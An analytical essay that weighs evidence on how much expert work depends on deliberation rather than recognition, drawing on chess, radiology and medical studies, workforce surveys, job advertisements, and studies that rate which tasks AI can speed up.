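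These losses also overstate the role of deliberate reasoning, because much of what a brief viewing prevents may be further recognition. The eyes cannot move around the film in a quarter of a second, so an observer may miss a small lesion because they never looked at it. Detection dropped considerably once viewing time fell below four seconds, which is long enough for several glances but hardly for a chain of reasoning. In a related study by Oestmann's group, described by Bilalić and colleagues, three readers improved when viewing time increased from a quarter of a second to one second but gained little from more time.

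That recognition comes from training. Bilalić and colleagues tested 16 radiologists, who had each examined over 10,000 X-rays, and 18 medical students. The students were guessing when they had a fifth of a second to look, while the radiologists did much better. The radiologists did less well when the X-rays were upside down, and an extra 300 milliseconds helped them only when the X-rays were upright. Extra time did not make up for missing experience in the mammogram study *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, where untrained viewers performed no better than chance even with no time limit.

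*Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2021) compared radiologists' first impressions of mammograms with their normal readings. Nineteen radiologists rated 60 sets of mammograms, 19 of them with cancer, after seeing them for half a second and again in their usual way. Their score was the chance that a radiologist would rate a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. They averaged 0.771 after the half-second view and 0.895 in normal viewing, which means their first impressions achieved about 69 per cent of their normal performance above chance.

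Across the 19 radiologists, however, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Glance scores explained roughly 3 per cent of the variance in how the radiologists ranked in normal reading. Anyone who read explained variance as a share of work would conclude that recognition does four fifths of chess and almost none of mammography. The average losses do not support that contrast at all. (With so few readers the true correlation could be higher, but the general point does not depend on it.)

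Radiologists even picked up some information at a glance that was missing from their considered ratings. Multiplying each radiologist's considered rating by the first-impression rating raised accuracy by about 3 per cent on average. So while deliberation can correct a mistaken first impression, it can also lead people to override a useful one.

A hunch is much less useful for ruling cancer out. In Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues' *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 readers rated 160 mammograms at a glance, then again about seven weeks later. Only 13 were consistent enough to meet a common minimum standard for reliability. A quarter of the images showed cancer, a quarter were normal images from women who stayed healthy, and the rest came from women diagnosed at a later screening. On average, the 20 images a reader found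 most suspicious included 11 with cancer and two normal ones, while the 20 least suspicious included five with cancer and four normal ones. The cancers were hard cases that one of two radiologists had originally missed, so these proportions would not hold in an ordinary clinic. But low suspicion gave the readers almost no information, and missing a cancer is the most serious mistake in screening.

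### Telling doctors to slow down

In trials, asking doctors to slow down has mostly failed to reduce their errors, although it seems that it should if haste causes them. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a study in which Geoffrey Norman encouraged trainee doctors to take their time. They spent longer on the cases but were no more accurate. In another trial, emergency physicians and trainees diagnosed no better in slow conditions without interruptions. A slow-down strategy also failed to help trainees and senior staff in a randomised trial that used written cases designed to mislead them.

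The doctors in the comparison groups were also free to deliberate, so these results don't show that diagnosis is nearly all recognition. The trials added a little deliberation to whatever the doctors would have done anyway, whereas a loss test takes deliberation away. If doctors already stop to think where it helps, as chess players do, a general instruction to slow down adds time mainly where it is useless.

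Some errors also have nothing to do with speed, because a doctor who has never learned about a disease will not diagnose it by slowing down. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* explains that researchers still disagree about whether doctors' errors come mainly from biased thinking or from gaps in their knowledge.

Sílvia Mamede and colleagues gave trainee doctors a more specific task. The trainees wrote down which findings supported their first diagnosis, which counted against it and what else could explain the case. This structured reflection improved their diagnoses in complex cases but made no difference in simple ones. This fits the chess results, in which players gained most from deliberation in difficult positions. It also suggests that the content of the extra thinking matters more than the time spent on it.

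### Fire commanders and the conditions for good intuition

Researchers can't run these experiments in a burning building, so Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about decisions they had made on the job. He concluded that "people with experience rarely engage in the process of choosing among several options". Recognising the type of situation brought a suitable action to mind, and they usually took it. In one case, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter and quieter than he expected, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor then collapsed into a basement fire he had not known about.

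But Klein's model also includes deliberate reasoning, which he calls mental simulation. Another lieutenant had to rescue a semiconscious woman who was hanging over the metal supports of a road sign. He had never met this situation, so he could not rely on recognition for a plan. He pictured a rescue harness attached from the front, then from behind, then a strap, and rejected each because she would slip off or the harness would injure her. He settled on a belt that firefighters wear on ladders. But he had not allowed for her being much slimmer than a firefighter in a thick coat, and she slid out of the belt into the arms of his colleague on a ladder below.

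The interviews show that experts can act well without comparing options, but they can't show how often this happens, because people remember incidents better when they were dramatic or ended well. Commanders may also have forgotten some of their reasoning, or made it up afterwards as people did when justifying their choices in the four-card puzzle.

Two conditions from Kahneman and Klein help predict where recognition will be enough: the environment must be predictable, and people must have the chance to learn its regularities. Learning them takes long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. Picking individual shares and forecasting politics many years ahead do not meet the first, so decades of practice produce confidence without skill. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who thought he could tell which patients on his ward were about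 to develop typhoid, and who checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

Radiology has regular patterns to learn, but feedback is often slow. If a radiologist misses a cancer at one screening, it may not be found until the next, about two years later. Even long experience can leave out the situation that matters. The pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 had 26,000 flight hours between them, but they did not recognise that their approach was unsafe, and the crash killed passengers. Researchers whom Vidulich and Tsang cite suggest that training had prepared such pilots for typical events but left them poorly equipped to notice an unusual one.

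An analyst can use these conditions to sort tasks before running any experiments. Setting a reserve for a new type of legal claim, for example, meets neither condition. Deliberation won't necessarily succeed at such a task, because careful reasoning may do no better than a hunch where the world is unpredictable.

### When a small gain carries most of the value

Gobet's objection to Chabris and Hearst was that fewer than two extra blunders per 1,000 moves is hardly a large loss. This is fair as a statement about moves, but it could badly understate the value of thinking, because a single blunder can lose a game that the player would otherwise have won. Treating a small gain in accuracy as a small gain in value is the other common error of interpretation.

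Suppose that an insurer's handlers settle 1,000 claims. By recognition alone they get 980 right, and with deliberation 990. Each correct settlement is worth £50 to the insurer, and the cost of a wrong one depends on the type of claim:

| Cost of each mistake | Value by recognition alone | Value with deliberation | Share of value due to deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £48,000 | £49,000 | 2% |
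| £2,000 | £9,000 | £29,500 | 69% |

Deliberation raises accuracy by one percentage point in both rows. When mistakes are cheap, it adds £1,000, which might not cover the handlers' extra hours. When mistakes are expensive, it adds £20,500, more than twice the earnings from recognition alone. An analyst couldn't see this difference from the accuracy figures alone.

Mistakes may also be larger when people don't deliberate. In the championship games that Vidulich and Tsang studied, moves made in under a minute included the fewest errors, but those errors were the largest on average, so counting errors alone would have made quick play look safer than it was.

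Handlers can get this gain without deliberating over every claim. If the ten avoidable mistakes all fall among 50 unusual files, and a handler can pick out those files at a glance, then careful work on 5 per cent of the claims delivers the whole gain. The share of time that experts spend deliberating can therefore be far smaller than the share of value that depends on deliberation.

### Habits in everyday life

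Researchers chose the tasks in these experiments, so the results don't show how people divide an ordinary day between recognition and deliberation. Studies of habit instead sample what people do in daily life. Wendy Wood, Jeffrey Quinn and Deborah Kashy (2002) had people record at regular intervals what they were doing and thinking about. The team classed an action as habitual if the person did it almost every day and usually in the same place. Amanda Rebar and colleagues (2025) sent prompts to people's phones at random times and asked how automatic their current activity was. Both teams found that much of everyday behaviour is habitual.

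Habit differs from recognition, so such a finding does not estimate how much work needs no reasoning. An accountant who works through a different company's books at the same desk every morning would meet Wood's definition of habit, although the work may be deliberate throughout. Rebar and colleagues reduced this problem by asking separately whether people had started an activity automatically and whether they were carrying it out automatically. For example, a claims handler may open the next file by habit and then spend half an hour working out which driver is telling the truth.

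The samples also cover whole days, including unpaid activities such as washing, eating and travelling. And people have to judge how automatic their own behaviour is, which is hard when they barely noticed it. To measure paid work in this way, researchers would have to prompt people during working hours, ask what they were trying to work out at that moment, and record which task it was part of, so that someone could later price the task.

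## Counting how often jobs call for deliberation

Studies of chess and X-ray reading show what experts lose when they can't deliberate, but not how much of the working week calls for deliberation. Researchers have estimated that by asking workers, searching job advertisements and classifying lists of tasks. The last method can give estimates from about 6 to about 49 per cent of working time, depending on one decision about what counts. All three methods measure work as people do it, so they don't show what AI systems can do, with reasoning mode on or off.

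### Asking workers

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, includes a simple version of the time test in its Survey of Adult Skills. Interviewers ask people how often they face complex problems for which finding a good solution takes at least 30 minutes, and offer five answers from "never" to "every day". The OECD's *Which skills are used where* reports that in the 2023 round, which covered 31 countries, only 13 per cent of workers said they faced such problems every day, and the average was less than once a week.

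In the survey's first round, about a decade earlier, the question defined the 30 minutes as time spent thinking of a solution, not carrying it out. By that standard, the claims handler's disputed collision falls just short, because the handler spent part of the half hour reading the file. The question also misses shorter deliberation, such as the five minutes spent checking the invoice. And it includes some deliberation that practice would remove, since a trainee may report a 30-minute problem that an experienced colleague would solve at a glance.

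Tuccio's *How Workers Use, or Don't Use, Their Skills in the Workplace* ranks countries by how often workers meet these problems. New Zealand comes first, followed by England, Ireland and the United States, while Japan, Lithuania, Poland and Croatia come last. Ability alone doesn't explain the ranking, since New Zealand is only 15th for adult literacy. Given the United States' high rank, the share of American workers who meet such problems daily is probably above 13 per cent.

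The OECD finds that managers, professionals and technicians use a broad range of cognitive and social skills more often than other workers, while machine operators and people in elementary occupations rely more on physical skills and dexterity. Even within the same occupation, graduates report solving complex problems notably more often than people with less education. Employers with more than 1,000 workers also score 0.27 points higher on the five-point scale than those with ten or fewer, after adjusting for the type of work.

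The results for education show that the threshold leaves out brief reasoning. Problem solving ranked 11th by frequency of use in that industry among the 12 skills the OECD compared, even though teaching seems to take a good deal of thought. A teacher may work out twenty times a day why a pupil is confused, but if each case takes only a minute, none meets the threshold.

How often workers solve problems is also different from the share of their working time they spend on it. Part-time workers scored 0.41 points lower on problem solving than similar full-time workers, even after the OECD adjusted for occupation and industry. Part of that gap may arise because someone who works two days a week has fewer days on which to encounter a problem, even if the work is just as demanding.

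Suppose that everyone in the 13 per cent works eight hours a day and spends 30 minutes of it on one complex problem. Those problems would take up about 6 per cent of their time, and 0.8 per cent of all working time if nobody else met any. If the same people spent all day on complex problems, the share of all working time would be 13 per cent, but they would still answer "every day". Both estimates leave out people who meet such problems weekly or monthly.

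The OECD chose to ask about frequency because people can recall it more easily than they can judge complexity, which depends on the person and the situation. This makes the answers more reliable, but the OECD accepts that frequency may not reflect how complex or critical a task is. An engineer who faces one hard problem a month that determines whether a bridge is safe scores lower than an office worker who spends half an hour every morning on a difficult timetable.

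Autor and Handel (2013), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, used a similar survey to test whether workers' own accounts add anything to official job descriptions. They asked a representative sample of American workers about the cognitive, interpersonal and physical activities in their jobs. The usual alternative is O*NET, the US government's database of each occupation's tasks, skills and abilities, which gives everyone in an occupation the same description.

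They found that tasks varied substantially among people with the same occupation. These differences helped predict who earned more, even after accounting for the occupation's O*NET description and the average answers of others in it. If workers had been guessing or describing their jobs flatteringly, their answers would have been unlikely to predict pay so consistently. Agasisti, Johnes and Paccagnella (2020), in *Tasks, Occupations and Wages in OECD Countries*, extended the analysis to 20 countries with the OECD's survey. An analyst who assigns one level of deliberation to every claims handler therefore misses differences between them, such as who gets the disputed collisions.

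### Searching job advertisements

Surveys of workers cover only recent decades. To look further back, the economist David Deming used job advertisements in *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job* (2021). He found that the share of American jobs requiring decision-making rose from 6 per cent in 1960 to 34 per cent in 2018. Nearly half of that increase came after 2007.

For 1960 to 2000, Deming used classified advertisements from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. Other researchers had already matched the wording of these advertisements to O*NET's list of work activities. Deming used three of these activities: making decisions and solving problems, developing objectives and strategies, and planning and prioritising work. Their keywords included "diagnosing", "judgment", "planning" and "goals". For 2007 to 2019, he searched for the same words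 and phrases in a large collection of job vacancies from Burning Glass Technologies.

Three newspapers from New York and Boston don't carry a typical sample of American jobs, so Deming weighted the advertisements to match the mix of occupations in census data. He also averaged the results over five years to reduce noise. The rise was only slightly smaller when he compared advertisements within the same occupations, or left out managers. Most of it therefore came from changes in how employers described the same kinds of job. Autor and colleagues also found changes within occupations in 2003.

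But an advertisement can change without the work changing. The words "planning" and "goals" could describe a salesperson who has to meet a monthly target. Longer advertisements also have more chances to include a keyword. If each sentence had a 3 per cent chance of containing one, for example, about 6 per cent of two-sentence advertisements would qualify, compared with about 35 per cent of 14-sentence advertisements. In principle, longer advertisements could produce a rise like Deming's even if the jobs stayed the same.

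Earnings are better evidence of a real change in work. American full-time workers' earnings peaked in their late thirties in 1960, but now peak in their mid-fifties. Deming found that pay grew much more after age 35 in occupations that involve a lot of decision-making, and that the growth of these occupations could explain nearly half of the shift towards later peaks since 1980. Wordier advertisements would not produce that pattern, so decision-making probably did become more common, although the earnings data don't confirm that its share rose to 34 per cent.

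### Decisions that experience makes easier

Deming's model treats a decision as a prediction, so the 34 per cent figure still does not measure the share of jobs that need deliberate reasoning. In the model, the result of an action depends on background facts. A nurse answering a call, for instance, has to consider the patient's symptoms, medical history and mood, predict how well each possible response would work, and choose the best.

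Workers learn to predict from earlier cases, but each additional case helps less. If a worker estimates the average result of an action from *n* independent cases, and results vary around that average with variance σ², the variance of the estimate's error is σ²/*n*. The first hundred cases therefore help far more than the next hundred. If σ² is four times as large, the worker needs four times as many cases to estimate the average equally well.

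This is why Deming expects people to learn more slowly in less predictable jobs, and their pay to keep rising for longer. At the other extreme, his model represents routine work as the case where the best action is the same whatever X is, so there is nothing to predict. Past cases also have to resemble the present one to be a good guide. These requirements are close to Kahneman and Klein's conditions for good intuition.

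A worker who predicts well because they have seen many earlier cases may be recognizing the answer rather than reasoning it out. Deming's definition of a decision covers both an experienced nurse who sees at once what a patient needs and one who works it out step by step, so his model doesn't distinguish them. Employers also choose how much freedom to give workers, so a job advertisement that mentions decision-making may describe the authority to decide rather than how much thought the job takes.

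Deming's results partly support both interpretations. The pattern in earnings did not appear when he replaced his measure with the "non-routine analytic" measure used by Autor and colleagues, which suggests that his keywords capture more than analysis. However, returns to experience in decision-making jobs were larger for people who scored well on tests of cognitive ability. That could mean these jobs involve a lot of reasoning, or that high scorers learn patterns faster.

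### Classifying every task

The third method starts with tasks. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) had language models rate nearly every task in O*NET for cognitive complexity, physical demands and rules restricting who may do it. Only the cognitive ratings are directly relevant to deliberation.

O*NET often combines different kinds of work in one task. For example, "Diagnose and repair heating systems" includes both working out the fault and fixing it by hand. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga separated such parts using O*NET's list of more detailed activities, turning 18,796 tasks across 923 occupations into 23,850 pairs of a task and an activity. The diagnosis then gets a higher cognitive rating than the repair.

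They defined five levels with a version of the manual test. To estimate each level's share of American working time, they combined the number of people in each occupation with the time each task probably takes. They inferred the task times from O*NET ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task is.

| Level | What a manual could do | Share of US labour time |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evident | Nobody needs one | 6.4% |
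| Procedural | It could contain the complete procedure | 44.6% |
| Contextual judgement | It could give guidelines, but the worker has to weigh the circumstances | 42.7% |
| Expert synthesis | It could only tell the reader to consult a specialist | 6.3% |
| Discovery | None exists, because the worker is producing new knowledge for others to follow | 0.1% |

A task's level doesn't depend on the prestige of the person doing it. A surgeon who dictates notes after an operation is doing self-evident work, and a lawyer who fills in a standard request for more time is doing procedural work. The instructions to the models included this point because the models tended to rate everything a prestigious professional does as difficult.

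The raters were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each received the same rulebook of about 5,200 words and a profile of the occupation, and had to write out its reasoning before choosing a level. When the three disagreed, they rated the task again after seeing the reasoning from the first round. The final rating was the one chosen by at least two models. After both rounds, there was a majority on all three scales for 98.5 per cent of the pairs.

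A majority among three raters is easy to reach, so repeating the whole procedure is a more useful test of its consistency. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ran it three times on 420 tasks. On average, two runs assigned the same cognitive level to about 86 per cent of the tasks.

They also compared their ratings with outside data, but these comparisons hardly test the cognitive levels. A rule that used only physical demands matched 81 per cent of earlier ratings of which tasks AI could speed up, and adding the cognitive level did not improve the match. They used occupational licence records to test the ratings of legal restrictions, and fatal injury rates to test a scale of the consequences of failure, which they later dropped. More capable models from the same three companies gave mostly similar ratings, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. A better check would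 be to have people who do the jobs rate a sample of the tasks, or to run the loss test on some of the tasks.

O*NET's task descriptions can also be years out of date. They still list developing film in a darkroom as a task for photographers and pasting up layouts as a task for graphic designers. Shares calculated from these descriptions may therefore not reflect current American work.

### From 6 to 49 per cent

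To turn these levels into an estimate, an analyst has to decide which of them need deliberate reasoning. If only expert synthesis and discovery do, the share is about 6 per cent of working time (6.3 + 0.1). If contextual judgement does too, the share rises by 42.7 points to about 49 per cent. Both estimates use the same tasks, raters and hours, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from how the analyst classifies contextual judgement.

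That level covers very different kinds of thinking. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga define it by the need to weigh trade-offs, adapt to circumstances or choose between reasonable options, so two workers may produce different but equally valid results. The claims handler who phones a customer because an email seems angry exercises contextual judgement by recognition. A manager who spends an afternoon working out cover for three absences with two available staff may be at the same level, but has to hold several constraints in mind at once.

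The raters had most trouble distinguishing contextual judgement from procedural work, the level below it. This boundary accounted for 47 per cent of their first-round disputes about cognitive level, and these disputes affected 18 per cent of all tasks. They matter a lot for an estimate of deliberation, though little for Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, who think AI can give substantial help on either side of the boundary. If the disputed tasks took up 18 per cent of working time, moving half of them across the boundary would change the 49 per cent figure by nine points, up or down.

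The lower figure is no more reliable. The raters disagreed about whether a task was contextual judgement or expert synthesis for 9 per cent of all tasks, while the top two levels together make up only about 6 per cent of working time. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of tasks and the other a share of hours, but a slight change in the definition of expertise could plausibly double or halve the estimate.

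The figures of 6 and 49 per cent aren't true limits either, because the manual test doesn't measure deliberation. Reconciling two sets of accounts by hand is procedural but can take hours of deliberation. A radiologist who spots a tumour at a glance uses specialist knowledge but deliberates very little.

A more honest calculation gives each level its own fraction. Let *p* be the fraction of procedural time that needs deliberation, *c* the fraction of contextual judgement and *e* the fraction of the top two levels combined. Ignoring self-evident work, the share of all working time in per cent is

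44.6*p* + 42.7*c* + 6.4*e*.

The estimate of 6 per cent assumes that *p* and *c* are 0 and *e* is 1. The estimate of 49 per cent assumes that *p* is 0 and the others are 1. Other values are at least as reasonable:

| *p* | *c* | *e* | Share of working time that needs deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 22% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1 | 43% |
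| 0 | 1 | 1 | 49% |

The middle rows are more believable than those at either end. Some contextual judgement probably requires deliberation, since this level would include much of the planning that managers do. But probably not all of it does, because much skilled judgement becomes recognition with practice. The choice between 17 and 43 per cent depends mostly on *c*, for which the taxonomy provides no value.

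An analyst could estimate *c* without rating all the tasks again, for example by sampling 200 contextual-judgement tasks, each with a chance of selection proportional to the hours it takes. People who know the jobs would then judge whether an experienced worker with good feedback could do each task well by recognition. A sample of that size would estimate *c* to within about seven percentage points, and so the final share to within about three. The judges could still be wrong, so it would be worth running the loss test on a few of the most important tasks.

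The answer is especially relevant to AI because much of this work happens on a computer. About 28 of the 43 points of contextual judgement come from tasks that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga rated as purely digital. These tasks, at least, don't require AI to see or handle physical objects.

### Workers, jobs and hours

The three counts use different units, so their results would differ even if everybody agreed on what deliberation is.

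| Method | What it counts | What qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD survey | Workers in 31 countries | Meeting a problem every day that takes at least 30 minutes to solve | 13% |
| Deming | American jobs, from advertisements | Wording about decisions, problems or planning | 34% in 2018 |
| Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | American working hours | Work at the top two levels, or the top three | 6% or 49% |

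In a hypothetical claims office, ten handlers each work 40 hours a week. Two specialise in disputed collisions and each spend 20 hours a week working through conflicting accounts, with at least one long problem every day. The other eight each deliberate for two hours a week, a few minutes at a time. The insurer advertised all ten jobs with the same text, asking for "problem-solving skills".

A survey would show that 20 per cent of these workers face a long problem every day. A search of the advertisements would show that 100 per cent of the jobs require problem solving. A perfect record of everyone's time would show that they spend 56 of 400 hours, or 14 per cent, deliberating. All three figures are correct, but averaging them would combine answers to three different questions.

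The same problem affects comparisons over time. If the insurer gave all its disputed collisions to one specialist, the survey's figure would fall to 10 per cent, although the office did as much deliberating as before. If it shared them equally among the ten handlers, each would spend 5.6 hours a week deliberating, and the figure could rise to 100 per cent. The share of workers who meet hard problems can therefore rise because firms have spread those problems among more people, even if the number of hard problems hasn't grown.

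Hours are the best starting point for estimating how much work needs deliberation, because an analyst can add them up across tasks without counting a whole worker or job when only part of the work needs it. But hours don't measure value. The specialists' 40 hours might prevent most of the insurer's large losses, or they might go to disputes over small sums that would be cheaper to settle immediately.

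Weighting the hours by wages brings the figure closer to a measure of value, but wages don't show what each task is worth by itself. Autor and Handel point out that jobs are bundles of tasks and that people choose the bundles that suit their skills. A flight attendant, for example, has to both deal with passengers and do physical work. The insurer likewise pays a handler one salary for the windscreen claims and the disputed collisions, so we can't tell from its payroll how much it would pay someone to do only the reasoning.

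## Reading studies that rate which tasks AI can do

After estimating how much work people do deliberately, an analyst still has to find out how much of it AI can do. Exposure studies seem to offer a quick answer. A task is exposed if AI could substantially speed it up, and researchers have rated nearly every task in the American economy this way. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known estimate, that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) found that policy research still relies on that study's scores, although the scores describe the AI of early 2023.

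### How one study rated the economy

Eloundou and colleagues took their task list from O*NET, which then had 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. They also used its 2,087 broader work activities, which different occupations share. These shared activities led to some odd results because the human raters mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both casino cashiers, who cash cheques in person, and online merchants, who email confirmations.

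The raters then judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes a worker of average skill, without lowering the quality of the result. They used three main labels:

- **E0:** the model would not save that much time, or would make the result worse.
- **E1:** the model could do it alone, through an interface such as ChatGPT.
- **E2:** the model could do it only with additional software, which did not have to exist yet.

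Another label, E3, covered tasks that needed the model to handle images, but the team counted these as E2 in its results. The team labeled repairing equipment E0 because it has to be done by hand. It labeled negotiating contracts E2 because both sides could write down their positions for a model to reconcile, although many people would first have to accept new tools.

The assumed system could only read and write text, handled about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year unless the user provided it. The instructions did not mention step-by-step reasoning, and models at the time normally answered immediately.

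Some of the raters were members of the team, and others had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. They knew the models well but came from few of the occupations they were rating. An early version of GPT-4 rated the tasks separately and agreed with the people on whether a task was E1 in 80.8 per cent of cases. Both gave that label to only about 15 per cent of tasks, so even random labelling in those proportions would have produced agreement on about 75 per cent. The figures imply that GPT-4 gave an E1 label to only about a third of the tasks that people had labelled E1.

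The team scored each occupation as E1 + 0.5 × E2, where E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with those labels. Tasks that O*NET calls "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones. The table applies the formula to an invented list of tasks for a motor claims handler, labeled according to the 2023 instructions.

| Task | Weight | Label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write settlement letters | 2 | E1 | 2 |
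| Check claims against customer records | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Work out which driver's account fits the photographs | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Inspect badly damaged cars | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Summarise cases for a manager | 1 | E1 | 1 |
| Train new handlers in person | 1 | E0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | | **5** |

The handler's exposure is 5 out of 10, or 50 per cent. It would be 30 per cent if only E1 counted and 70 per cent if E2 counted in full. If a rater rated the collision task E0, the score would fall to 40 per cent, and a count of workers with at least half their tasks exposed would no longer include any handler in the country. Real ratings of similar work are also sensitive to such decisions. Insurance appraisers for car damage were among the five occupations whose scores varied most in the study.

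The weights do not measure time. If a handler spent 30 hours a week on disputed collisions and one hour on letters, both tasks would still have a weight of 2. Eloundou and colleagues admitted that ignoring how important each task is gave some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

The study's headline figure depends heavily on the formula used. Only 3 per cent of American workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, according to the human ratings. The share rose to 19 per cent, the headline figure, when tasks that needed additional software counted at half weight, and to 49 per cent when they counted in full.

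### Earlier scores for occupations and abilities

Economists published such percentages long before ChatGPT, for systems that could do much less. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had experts label the occupations they felt most sure about, then used a statistical classifier to estimate the rest. They concluded that 47 per cent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn corrected the method by looking at tasks rather than whole occupations, and estimated that on average only 9 per cent of jobs across 21 OECD countries were at high risk. If experts rate bookkeepers as highly automatable because many of them enter data all day, for example, a count by occupation includes all 100 bookkeepers in a town. A count based on each person's tasks might include only 20 of them if the other 80 spend much of the week advising clients. Autor and Handel's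 finding that tasks vary a great deal within occupations supports the task-based method.

Felten, Raj and Seamans started instead from the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation, such as written comprehension, and linked them to areas in which AI had advanced. Their method does not require anyone to judge individual tasks, but it does not show what a worker uses an ability for. For example, a clerk who recognises a standard form and a lawyer who works through an unfamiliar contract both need written comprehension.

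These older scores are poor guides to which occupations are exposed to language models. When Eloundou and colleagues compared several measures at once, occupations with high Frey and Osborne scores tended to have lower exposure, other things being equal. The ability scores were mostly unrelated to exposure.

### How reliable the ratings are

More recent measures do not agree well either. According to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, Gimbel and colleagues (2026) compared seven leading measures and found that they agreed least about the most exposed occupations. This is a serious weakness, since people use the scores to find those occupations. Lund and colleagues describe a separate study by Frank and colleagues (2025) in which some measures were negatively correlated.

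Some of the disagreement comes from which AI model does the rating. Yin and colleagues gave the same task descriptions to GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14 to 51 per cent depending on the model, one of the researchers writes in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor). Lund and colleagues say the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work.

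A single model can also give the same task different labels. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and more than 20 per cent of the labels changed. They argued that labels produced this way reflect impressions left over from the model's training, and that models should have to rate tasks from evidence. When they supplied news reports, research abstracts and O*NET's descriptions of working conditions, fewer than 1.6 per cent of labels changed with the temperature.

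Consistent labels can still be wrong, so five people compared the two labels for 200 tasks on which the methods disagreed, without knowing which method had produced which label. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1 per cent of cases. However, the five were the researchers and members of their group, not people who did the jobs.

In November, the same researchers ran a stricter test for *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026). Seven openly available reasoning models rated all 18,796 tasks in the current O*NET, with and without the extra material. The material brought the occupation scores somewhat closer to actual use of Anthropic's Claude, but it made the models slightly worse at telling physical tasks from non-physical ones. They scored a random non-physical task above a random physical one 91.5 per cent of the time without the material and 88.5 per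 cent with it.

The evidence mainly lowered the scores. The share of workers in occupations with exposure above 50 per cent fell from 52.8 to 29.9 per cent, even though the models and the definition of exposure stayed the same. Evidence makes ratings more stable and easier to inspect, but it has not yet given analysts an overall level of exposure they can trust.

The November study also varied the weight on tasks that need additional software or image capabilities, which Eloundou and colleagues had set at 0.5. The table shows the number of American workers, in millions, in occupations with exposure above 50 per cent. For the last column, the researchers gave more influence to the models whose ratings best matched Claude use.

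| Weight | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | Seven models, 2026 | Seven models, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The 2023 ratings imply that anywhere from about 4 to 57 per cent of workers are exposed to AI, depending on the weight given to additional software. The newer ratings imply more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings if only direct help counts, but fewer if additional software counts in full. The number falls in the second case because GPT-4 had put 41.4 per cent of tasks in the categories that needed software or images, while the newer models put only 12 to 24 per cent there. Mouchel and colleagues point out that evidence about AI cannot determine the right weight, because it depends on how much credit an analyst wants to give to software that nobody has built.

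Adjusting the scores to reflect Claude use also has a drawback, because Claude's users are concentrated in well-paid office work. The adjustment lowered the share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers in highly exposed occupations from 4.7 per cent in the 2023 ratings to 0.5 per cent, and raised the share for the highest-paid fifth from 34.2 to 38.4 per cent. A government that used the adjusted scores to decide who is offered retraining would offer more of it to the highest-paid workers.

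### Comparing ratings with use

Exposure ratings appear to be a poor guide to what AI does at work. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, compared the ratings with records of how people use Claude. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory help with 94 per cent of tasks, but use of Claude covered 33 per cent.

This gap does not show that the remaining tasks are beyond AI. People may use another company's AI for them, and Massenkoff and McCrory ignored tasks with fewer than 100 recorded uses. Massenkoff and McCrory also gave tasks that Claude helps a person do half as much weight as tasks it carries out itself, so an occupation whose workers got Claude's help with every task, but never handed one over completely, would score only 50 per cent.

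The comparison also cannot reveal ratings that were too low. Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task counts as observed only if its 2023 exposure score is at least 0.5. If thousands of people used Claude for a task that GPT-4 had labelled E0, the measure would still be zero. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) makes the general point that a score built partly from theoretical exposure is not independent evidence of adoption.

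A survey avoids this problem because it can cover tasks regardless of how they were rated. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important activities for their occupation, then reported which ones they regularly did and which of those they had used generative AI for.

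Depending on the measure, exposure scores explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7 and 44 per cent across tasks. These percentages are not shares of work. Clerical and administrative work had low adoption relative to its exposure scores, perhaps because of privacy rules or workers' limited technical skills. Some work with low exposure scores had high adoption, typically where people had a lot of freedom in how they did their jobs.

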